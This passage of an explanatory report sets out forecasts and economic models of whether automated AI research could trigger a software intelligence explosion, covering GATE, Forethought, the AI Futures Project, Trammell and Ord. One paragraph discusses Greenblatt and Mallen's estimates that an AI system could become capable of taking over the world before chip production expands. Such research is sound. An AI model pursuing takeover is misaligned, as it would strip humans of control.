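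GATE also measures research input in dollars, and a dollar buys the same amount of research however good AI becomes. Epoch's team argues that money can stand for both human and automated research, and that users can change λ to represent either. But in the software loop, every improvement lets the same chips run more automated researchers, whereas in GATE, better software raises research input only by enlarging the economy that the planner draws money from. This makes a large difference, because Epoch's team chose φ to fit returns to researchers' labour of about r = 1.25, and at that value software progress would accelerate in a loop driven by researchers alone.

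GATE also leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot represent Erdil and Barnett's bottleneck. It therefore assumes modest software feedback, so its results are not evidence that the feedback is modest. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the gap and report that some AI researchers find GATE far too conservative because it does not allow for a software intelligence explosion. Software in the model can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

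Epoch warns in its FAQ for GATE that the model is likely to predict poorly near full automation and afterwards. In GATE, training compute is useful mainly because it lets AI do more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. A software intelligence explosion would happen in this period, when AI systems could do all AI research and might go on to surpass people.

GATE shows that, under standard economic assumptions, broad automation could produce very fast growth without automated science. It can't show that broad automation matters more than automated research, because it holds all technology outside AI constant and AI raises output only by doing tasks.

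### Erdil's dates and probabilities

Erdil's April 2025 essay on timelines uses this argument to forecast when remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home, will be fully automated. His median was about 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

He first estimated how much AI would earn if it did all this work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, and got about $20 trillion. He then asked when Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that revenue. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would get there in seven or eight years. But Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising steadily since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and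 at that pace it would take centuries.

Erdil thought an intermediate path was most plausible, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice after inflation. The Nvidia trend he relied on covered only about two years. If revenue went back to doubling every year, his method would give a date in the early 2030s.

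He based his second estimate on compute. He expects that at first, AI systems will need at least as much computation to do remote work as the people who do it now. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, based on his estimate of a single brain's computing power. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains. The AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, a figure that had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much more capable.

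Erdil's timeline for automating remote work partly depends on software feedback being modest, so it adds no evidence for that view. He expects growth to slow unless some feedback loop sustains it, and he thinks broad automation could sustain it only after AI has taken over much of the economy. If automated research sped up AI progress first, remote work could be automated much sooner than he expects.

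### Economic value and the speed of AI progress

The growth figures measure how much research has added to output, but the dispute over software is about how fast AI can improve. AI research has been a tiny part of the economy's R&D. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which is about half a percent of the roughly $1 trillion that American firms spend on R&D each year. The historical average mostly reflects work on drugs, cars, aircraft and other products, so it provides very little evidence about whether better AI software would speed up further software improvements.

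Past shares may also be a poor guide to growth once research is automated. Research's contribution to growth depends on its elasticity and on how fast research input grows. Human research staffs grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research input many times over. Even with Erdil and Barnett's lower elasticity of about 0.12, ten times as much research would eventually raise output by about a third, and with 0.3 it would double output. Nobody has seen research grow that quickly, so it is unclear whether elasticities estimated from small changes would hold.

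More capable AI could also matter a lot before it added much to national income. A government with much better AI than its rivals might gain a large advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design while most of the economy worked as before. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, a software explosion could still happen.

The Epoch AI researchers' claim about the order of automation matters more for the timing of a software explosion than for its size. If AI takes over AI research only after most other jobs, the feedback loop starts later, but the size of the explosion still depends on compute and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A late start could even make progress faster, because a rapidly growing economy would be adding chips at the same time, which would ease the limit set by a fixed stock.

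## The case for a software intelligence explosion

Forecasters who expect an explosion mostly accept that research needs compute. They think automation would add so much research labour that software would still improve several times faster on the same chips, and that each improvement might then speed up the next. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025).

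### How many researchers automation would add

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company can use the chips from a finished training run to run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the compute behind a frontier model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. By their count, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and most of them do not work on the most capable systems.

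Eth and Davidson acknowledge, however, that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. They expect the computation needed to fall quickly as software improves. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months at the time, and they guess that it would double every month or two soon after full automation.

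After that, r determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down, but software could improve quickly even if they slow down. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. If λ is 1, meaning parallel researchers never get in one another's way, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this 30-fold gain to the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined, but it would come when AI could already do all AI research. With r = 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

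Eth and Davidson start their estimate of r from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They raise it to between 1 and 4 because better software also makes models more capable, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips would be fixed. That range falls on both sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion, so their March argument shows that an explosion is plausible but not that it is likely. They call one "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people do not intervene. They also expect r to fall as software nears its limits, so they think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early.

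### Three years of progress in one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a chance of about 60% that software alone would deliver more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would deliver more than ten. A year of progress here means a typical recent year's gain from compute and software together, which they take to be about a tenfold rise in effective compute, with software contributing half of the progress. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve, on average, at six times its recent pace.

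The forecast begins on the day an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Research labour rises 900-fold, while experiment compute stays fixed. Nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal risks.

Davidson and Houlden gathered several estimates of how much this would speed up software progress. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated an average speed-up of 5-fold for overall AI progress, or 10-fold for software. Their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28-fold. Another estimate, based on interviews for *AI 2027* about how researchers would cope with less compute, was 21-fold.

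A simple calculation gives a 15-fold rise in research input. Parallel workers duplicate effort, so 30 times as many researchers provide only about 8 times (30^0.6) as much labour. The 30-fold gain in speed is not discounted, so effective labour rises about 230-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and that labour and compute have equal weights, so research input rises by the square root of 230.

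They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose low figures partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

Progress then follows the Jones equation. With σ = 1, equal weights and fixed compute, research input F rises with the square root of research labour, and labour rises in proportion to software efficiency A. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). Davidson and Houlden's middle values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, make the exponent 0.05, so each doubling of software efficiency speeds up progress by only about 3.5%. When labour is half of the input, progress accelerates if the returns to all research input, λ/β, are above 2. Here they are just above it, at 2.4. Davidson and Houlden report half of 2.4, or 1.2, as the returns to labour alone.

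In the middle case, most of the progress comes from the initial jump in the pace of software improvement. If software kept improving at eight times its recent pace, without accelerating further, a year would bring four years of AI progress.

To estimate probabilities, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, varying the starting speed-up, the returns to labour, the penalty for working in parallel and the distance to the ceiling on software. The returns to labour started between 0.4 and 3.6 and fell steadily to zero at the ceiling, which they placed 6 to 16 years of progress away.

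| Years of AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

Their range for the starting speed-up explains much of the one-year column. On the logarithmic scale they used, about 60% of that range is above sixfold, and about 17% is above the twentyfold pace needed for ten years of progress in one year. These shares nearly match the results, so simulations that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out over a year. The feedback loop matters more over four months. Three years of progress in four months takes an 18-fold pace. Only about a fifth of the starting values are that high, but 41% of the simulations reach that pace.

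Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The model holds compute fixed, which makes its forecast too low if companies keep buying chips. But AI systems that come before full automation would use up some of the easy gains, and this makes the forecast too high. When they let AI's contribution grow gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model barely changed the results.

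Three years of progress is a large gain. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. Davidson and Houlden also cite rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He estimates that six years of progress, a millionfold rise in effective compute, might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 automated researchers would then have 30 million.

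This forecast differs from Erdil and Barnett's because it assumes that σ is 1. With their value of 0.7 and equal weights, the same 230-fold rise in effective labour raises research input only about fourfold, and the ceiling is fivefold. Making three years of progress in one year would then be impossible, because it requires a sixfold pace. At σ = 0.8, the starting speed-up would be a little over sixfold. Small changes in σ, which nobody has measured well, therefore change the 60% figure a lot. The surveys are separate evidence for a large speed-up, but they record what a handful of researchers expect from tools that none of them has used.

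### Even odds from recent trends

Greenblatt was less confident, based on the growth of language models. In a comment under a post he wrote with Alex Mallen in early 2025, he put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. To count, the loop also had to raise effective compute more than 500-fold above its previous trend, which is about five years of algorithmic progress at the pace he assumed.

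Greenblatt's estimate starts from three growth rates. Algorithms for language models had been improving 3- to 4-fold a year, available hardware had been growing about 4-fold a year, and the number of researchers, adjusted for quality, had roughly doubled each year. To allow for duplicated effort, he counted that doubling as 2^0.7, or 1.6, times the labour.

He then had to estimate how much labour and compute each contribute to progress. He concluded from his own guesses and some poll questions that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. If σ is 1, that gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

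With these weights, research input grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, r is about 1.5. But only labour grows in a software-only loop, so whether growth accelerates depends on 0.6 × 1.5, or about 0.9. Greenblatt also guessed that doubling algorithmic efficiency slightly more than doubles the useful output of AI researchers, because some improvements make them better as well as cheaper. His exponent of 1.1 brings the result to almost exactly 1. His first version of the calculation contained an error, which he acknowledged after a reader worked it out this way.

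The result is fragile. If researchers with a tenth of their compute worked three times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, it would fall from about 1 to about 0.8. Davidson argued that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour, which would raise the result to about 1.8. Greenblatt largely accepted this and moved to perhaps 60%. Both still assumed that σ is 1.

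Greenblatt and Mallen care more about whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had greatly expanded chip production. They call an AI system "takeover-capable" if, alone or with human allies, it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over when nobody else had powerful AI. They count chip production as greatly expanded if AI labour raises it more than tenfold above its trend. Such an expansion would require new factories and the cooperation of many companies and governments, which would give the world time to notice and respond.

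Their post puts the chance that this route is feasible at about 75%, and that it happens at about 60%, assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. The figures can exceed 50% because the route does not need a runaway loop. A single burst of software progress, the purchase of many existing chips, or a major new algorithm might be enough.

### Better choice of experiments

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, addresses the compute limit by pointing to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. An AI system with better taste would learn more from each experiment that a lab's chips allow. In the CES function, better taste works like extra experiment compute, so it raises the ceiling that Erdil and Barnett rely on.

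The group's members estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a typical researcher at the same company. Some forecasters think this suggests plenty of room for improvement, since the two researchers have nearly the same brains and similar training. If modest differences between people have such large effects, AI systems that differ from people much more might do far better. Comparing people cannot show how much better, and an AI system with excellent research taste would still need some experiments.

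The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, simulates AI taking over coding, then reaching the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improving itself without human help. Compute grows throughout the simulation, so AI can become far more capable even if the software loop alone would die out.

To see whether taste could sustain a loop by itself, the group combined estimates of how much taste varies among people, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They measured progress by how much AI speeds up software research. In the middle case, each doubling of that speed-up took 20% longer than the last, so the loop fizzled. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the doublings shortened at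 least that quickly in only 17% of the new simulations.

The forecasts are for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The group considers coding fully automated when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A superintelligence is an AI system that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, superintelligence followed within a year 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

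The group has since come to expect the full automation of coding sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group extrapolated from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from all three. It also judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

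The same update made the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now simulates the training run that a company needs before it can apply its software improvements. Lifland partly offset this by assuming that AI's research taste would improve faster. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, set a minimum of six months between full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work, to account for delays that the model might miss.

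The group now describes its forecasts as conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government action to slow AI down. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

None of this settles how strong the software loop is. An earlier date for automated coding is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, and the group's takeoff forecasts include growth in compute, which Forethought leaves out.

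### What the forecasts measure

The forecasts on each side are hard to compare. Erdil's 10% is the chance that algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months within a decade, whereas Forethought's 60% concerns average speed over a year and assumes that full automation has already happened. Erdil gave about a 30% chance to the full automation of remote work within ten years, and he thinks AI research is not much easier to automate. If the speed-up requires that automation, his 10% implies about a one-in-three chance once automation arrives. In about 40% of Forethought's simulations, the initial speed-up is more than tenfold, so the two sides may be fairly close on this narrower question.

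Other forecasts concern the total gain. Erdil and Barnett expect less than a tenfold improvement in software efficiency before the feedback loop fizzles out, while three years of progress in Forethought's sense is about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Ho and Davidson both gave probabilities for a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year, but how much acceleration that represents depends on the current pace of software progress. It equals five years of progress if software already improves about tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, and ten years on Forethought's assumption that software supplies half of a tenfold yearly gain.

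Greenblatt's 50% and Eth and Davidson's argument concern whether growth accelerates by itself. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. They give the same figure for a separate claim, that three years of progress would happen in one. Progress with returns below 1 can reach that pace if it starts fast enough, and progress with returns slightly above 1 can fall short if it starts slowly.

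| Author and date | Forecast | Probability | Fixed compute? | Assumption that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett, March 2025 | The software loop fizzles out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency | No number; a singularity is unlikely by default | Yes | Compute and researchers are about as hard to substitute as capital and labour in factories (σ near 0.7) |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for a few consecutive months within a decade | About 10% | Nearly; the world's stock at most doubles | Compute and researchers are complements |
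| Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | Five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year | About 15% | Counts software gains only | Compute bottlenecks are probably strong |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | A software-only singularity is feasible and adds more than 500-fold to the trend | About 50%, later perhaps 60% | Yes | Labour has a weight of 0.6 in research, with σ = 1 |
| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | AI becomes takeover-capable before AI labour raises chip production more than tenfold | 75% feasible, 60% in practice | No | How capable an AI system must be to take over |
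| Eth and Davidson, Forethought, March 2025 | Software progress keeps accelerating after full automation | No number; "at least decently likely" | Yes | r stays above 1 when compute stops growing |
| Davidson, 2025 | Effective compute rises by five orders of magnitude within a year | 10–40% | Yes | How high the ceiling set by compute is |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, August 2025 | Software alone brings more than 3, or more than 10, years of AI progress in under a year | About 60%, about 20% | Yes | A median eightfold starting speed-up, with σ = 1 |
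| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence follows full automation of coding within 1 year, or within 3 | 30%, 60% | No | How quickly AI's research taste improves |

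## The argument that research can be divided only so far

In the forecasts of an explosion, extra researchers add less because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, but adding more of them always speeds up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, now Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time, however much it spends. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence cannot show when it would come or whether growth would keep accelerating. That puts him somewhere between Erdil and Barnett, who expect the feedback loop to die out, and the forecasters at Forethought.

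### From a discount to a limit

In the Jones equation, λ discounts the gains from adding researchers who work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 63 times faster, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times faster, which is enough to fit ten years of progress into a day.

Trammell's counterexample is a team of engineers trying to make a robot factory build robots faster. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory built robots any faster. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

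A firm that doubles its workers and machines can at least do the same things twice and sell twice as much. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a paper are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if a lab can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at once.

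His rule is that effective research input equals whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it. In symbols:

F = min(E, P)

- F is effective research input, as in the Jones equation.
- E is raw research effort, such as the number of automated researchers that a lab's chips can run.
- P is the most effort that the lab can put to use at once with its present parallelization technology.

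Erdil and Barnett's argument about compute has a similar structure, since a CES function with σ at zero also reduces to the smaller of two inputs. But a company can raise the limit they describe by buying chips, whereas P rises only when someone finds a better way to divide the work or speed up its steps. Trammell's limit could therefore hold even in an economy that was building chips very quickly.

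### Three cases

Trammell thinks that research has usually been constrained more by a shortage of raw effort than by limits on dividing that effort, and that automation could reverse this by making effort grow extremely fast. What happens then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit never matters and the conventional models are right. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

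The Jones equation gives numerical values for these boundaries. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies P by 2^p. Once P is the scarcer input, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to A^(pλ − β). This rate rises if p is above 1/r (which equals β/λ), stays constant if p equals 1/r, and falls if p is below 1/r, even though r is above 1.

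For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5 and p has to exceed two-thirds. The table assumes that the limit already holds on the day of full automation and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The figures are illustrative, not Trammell's estimates.

| p | Rise in usable research effort per doubling of software | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
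|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.74-fold | 0.95 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| 0.67 | 1.59-fold | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 1.07 | 13.9 | 41.8 |

The equation reaches infinity in a little under eight months with p = 1, in about eighteen and a half months with p = 0.8, and never in the last two rows. But in every row software improves a thousandfold within fourteen months, which nobody in this debate would call modest. The shape of the curve matters much more for the second year than for the first.

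Progress in the first year depends mostly on the starting pace, which depends on how much of the new research effort a lab can use immediately. With λ at 0.6, if automation supplies 100 times the effort and the lab can use all of it, progress speeds up about 16-fold. If the lab can use only ten times the old effort, progress speeds up about fourfold. A limit that starts low would therefore help the case for modest feedback more than one that rises slowly.

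### What past growth rates can show

Forecasters usually judge whether the loop will explode by comparing how fast software and research input have grown. If software has grown more slowly, r is below 1 and the loop fizzles out with or without Trammell's limit. If software has grown faster, the old model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome still depends on p. Data from a period when raw effort was the scarce input cannot be used to estimate p.

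Evidence of high returns is therefore weaker support for an explosion than it was before this argument, though evidence of low returns still counts against one. Trammell does not estimate p, which he calls an important empirical question that has barely been studied. He also says the limit may not prevent or even delay an explosion.

### Serial steps and coordination

Trammell argues that no lab could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

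This gives experiments what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for others to finish, both within a training run and from one experiment to the next. If answering a question takes five two-day experiments, each designed using the results of the last, the answer takes at least ten days, even for a lab with a million researchers and unlimited chips. More chips let the lab work on more questions at once, but shortening any one sequence of experiments requires a technical advance, such as faster chips.

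Coordination also limits how many researchers a lab can use. A million researchers are useful only if they pursue different promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell thinks AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects that switching from human to automated researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. A limit would still remain, and raising it would itself be a research problem.

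Serial depth is a more serious problem than coordination for Forethought's August 2025 forecast. Most of the extra research labour in that forecast comes from faster thinking, which contributes a factor of 30, while extra copies contribute a factor of only about eight. Coordination problems affect the extra copies but do little to the faster thinking. Serial depth does limit the faster thinking, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for a two-day experiment.

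### Better researchers

Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and he lists other ways automation could speed up research. AI systems could become more intelligent, or develop better research taste, much faster than people can. They will presumably not leave a company to found a competitor, which could help technology a great deal according to some growth models. They could also eventually think more differently from one another than people do, though at present they think too much alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

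More intelligent researchers could get around part of the limit. One who finds the answer in two successive experiments instead of five finishes sooner without faster chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the related possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius. If so, an estimate based only on how many AI copies the chips can run will understate what more capable AI would add.

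*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out a version of this for the period before full automation. Research there consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do a share s of them. With unlimited compute, research capacity approaches a fixed bound:

L / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human research labour and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, the bound is four times what people could do alone. If AI can do 90% of them, it is 100 times. Making AI cheaper to run brings a lab closer to its bound, but the bound rises only when AI can do more of the tasks. The bound disappears when AI can do everything, which is where Trammell's problem begins, so the formula doesn't show how much greater ability would help after that. But because the bound rises as AI can do more tasks,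 it is risky to treat a limit on headcount as a limit on progress.

### An experiment on small models

Trammell proposes measuring how far research can be divided by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. Researchers would record how much each group improves the model's training efficiency and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. They would then spend more on coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Fixing the period separates the inefficiency of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas over time. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have also called for experiments on AI research.

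The paper behind the report, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second approach that needs no agents. Researchers could check which past improvements to NanoGPT work independently and which work only in combination with earlier ones. The independent improvements could all have been found at the same time, while those that depend on earlier ones probably had to come later.

Either study would give more evidence about coordination than about serial depth. A NanoGPT run is very short compared with the months a frontier model takes to train, so a week allows far more rounds of trial and error than a frontier lab gets. The agents would also need chips in proportion to their numbers. If a hundred agents shared the compute of ten, a disappointing result might only mean that they lacked the compute to run enough experiments, which is the bottleneck Erdil and Barnett describe, not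 Trammell's.

Parts of the method already exist. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites Andrej Karpathy's *Autoresearch* (2026) as an early case of AI running experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Trammell's test would compare many such efforts of different sizes.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the Jones equation, a software improvement makes every automated researcher better as soon as someone finds it. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, and someone has to train and deploy that successor before it can start on the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that AI ability can grow towards infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

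Suppose that every turn takes a month. Only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite on every date however large the gains become. Ord's theorem covers the general case, in which turns can differ in length. Ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two things are true:

- the lengths of all the turns, added together without end, come to a finite total
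- ability would grow past every level if the turns went on for ever.

If the first turn takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many turns fit into two years. If the nth turn instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the turns also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total time to have a limit. Ten turns take about 35 months and a thousand take about 90. Larger gains per turn cannot make up for this. In Ord's example, a loop that multiplies ability by 2^A on every turn still has no singularity, because its turns shrink only as 1/n. A loop whose turns shrink slightly faster than 1/n does have one, even if it adds only 1/n to ability on the nth turn.

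Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects each kind of loop to have a minimum time. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. Rewriting an agent's scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work, can take seconds. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of gains unless the slower parts improve too.

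If the loop has a minimum length and each turn multiplies ability by a constant factor, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain and accelerates while automation shortens the loop. It then settles into a faster exponential before leveling off near some ceiling. The middle of this path looks much like Trammell's third case, where automation raises the growth rate only once.

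However, ruling out a singularity does not show that software feedback is modest. If AI ability starts at 2 on some scale and squares every month, it passes 10^19 in six months without ever reaching a singularity. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

Much like Trammell, Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. For example, if some measure of ability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a forecaster using the standard equation would infer that a singularity was coming, but that pattern would never produce one even if it continued indefinitely. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would like AI companies to report their generation times,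 particularly for the two main stages of training.

### Whether training can keep getting shorter

The longest step in the loop today is usually training a new model from scratch, which takes months. Eth and Davidson addressed this objection in their March 2025 paper for Forethought, before Ord's result, and argued that a lab can use part of its software gains to shorten training. If training runs take two months and software then makes training 30 times more efficient, the lab can train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Companies also have some choice over how long a run lasts, and in an explosion they would want shorter runs because models would soon be out of date. Eth and Davidson conclude that the length of runs could eventually approach zero, and that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

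In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson roughly estimated how much retraining would delay acceleration. On his middle estimate, if retraining took no time, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because the lab uses one of the doublings to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much greater in the most extreme scenarios. If software would otherwise have to double only once to double the pace, with retraining it has to double twice.

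A simulation gave a much longer delay. It assumes that a 100-day training run has just produced AI that can do all AI research, and that the lab splits its chips evenly between research and continual retraining. The simulated software level goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if improvements took effect without retraining. Starting from a 30-day run, it takes about 10 months. The first estimate is lower because it assumes that labs gradually shorten their runs as automation approaches, while in the simulation runs are still long when automation arrives. Davidson presents these results as a rough research note. He thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become much shorter or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

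Both estimates assume that training runs can go on shrinking, which Ord doubts. He notes that Eth and Davidson do not claim labs could really make an endless series of such improvements, and he expects the length of a run to settle at some limit and end the acceleration early. Davidson adds that retraining could slow an explosion much more if labs cannot spread the training work over enough chips at once. Trammell's serial depth is relevant to this dispute because training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. An improvement that removes steps shortens the run, while one that only reduces the computation in each step saves chips but may not save much time if the lab had already spread each step as widely as it could.

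How much a minimum turn length matters depends on how much each turn improves software. Three years of progress in one year, in Forethought's sense, is about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. To reach that, each turn would have to improve software about 1.8-fold if turns take a month, 5.6-fold if they take three months, and 32-fold if they take six. A software explosion on Forethought's scale would be hard to achieve if turns stayed at six months but quite possible if they got down to a month, though neither case would produce a singularity.

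## Estimates of the returns to software research

Nearly every forecast in this debate starts from past returns to software research, though Trammell and Ord doubt that these can settle whether automating research would lead to runaway progress. Most published values of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, derive from a 2024 paper by Erdil and colleagues, which estimated r for several kinds of software. Epoch's *GATE* team took its value of about 1.25 from that paper and allowed for roughly an order of magnitude of uncertainty. Eth and Davidson's paper and the later forecast that Davidson and Houlden wrote for Forethought in August 2025 also draw heavily on the 2024 estimates, so these sources do not independently confirm one another.

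### Computer chess

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength, each new version adds. They also publish how much strength the engine gains from running on a faster computer. Erdil and colleagues used those figures to convert Elo into software efficiency, with about 99 points counting as a doubling. They measured research input as the number of tests per day that developers ran on proposed changes. They had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and daily figures for research input.

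They then fitted a version of the Jones equation with random noise, choosing the parameters that made the observed history most likely. The noise had to allow for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error above this estimate.

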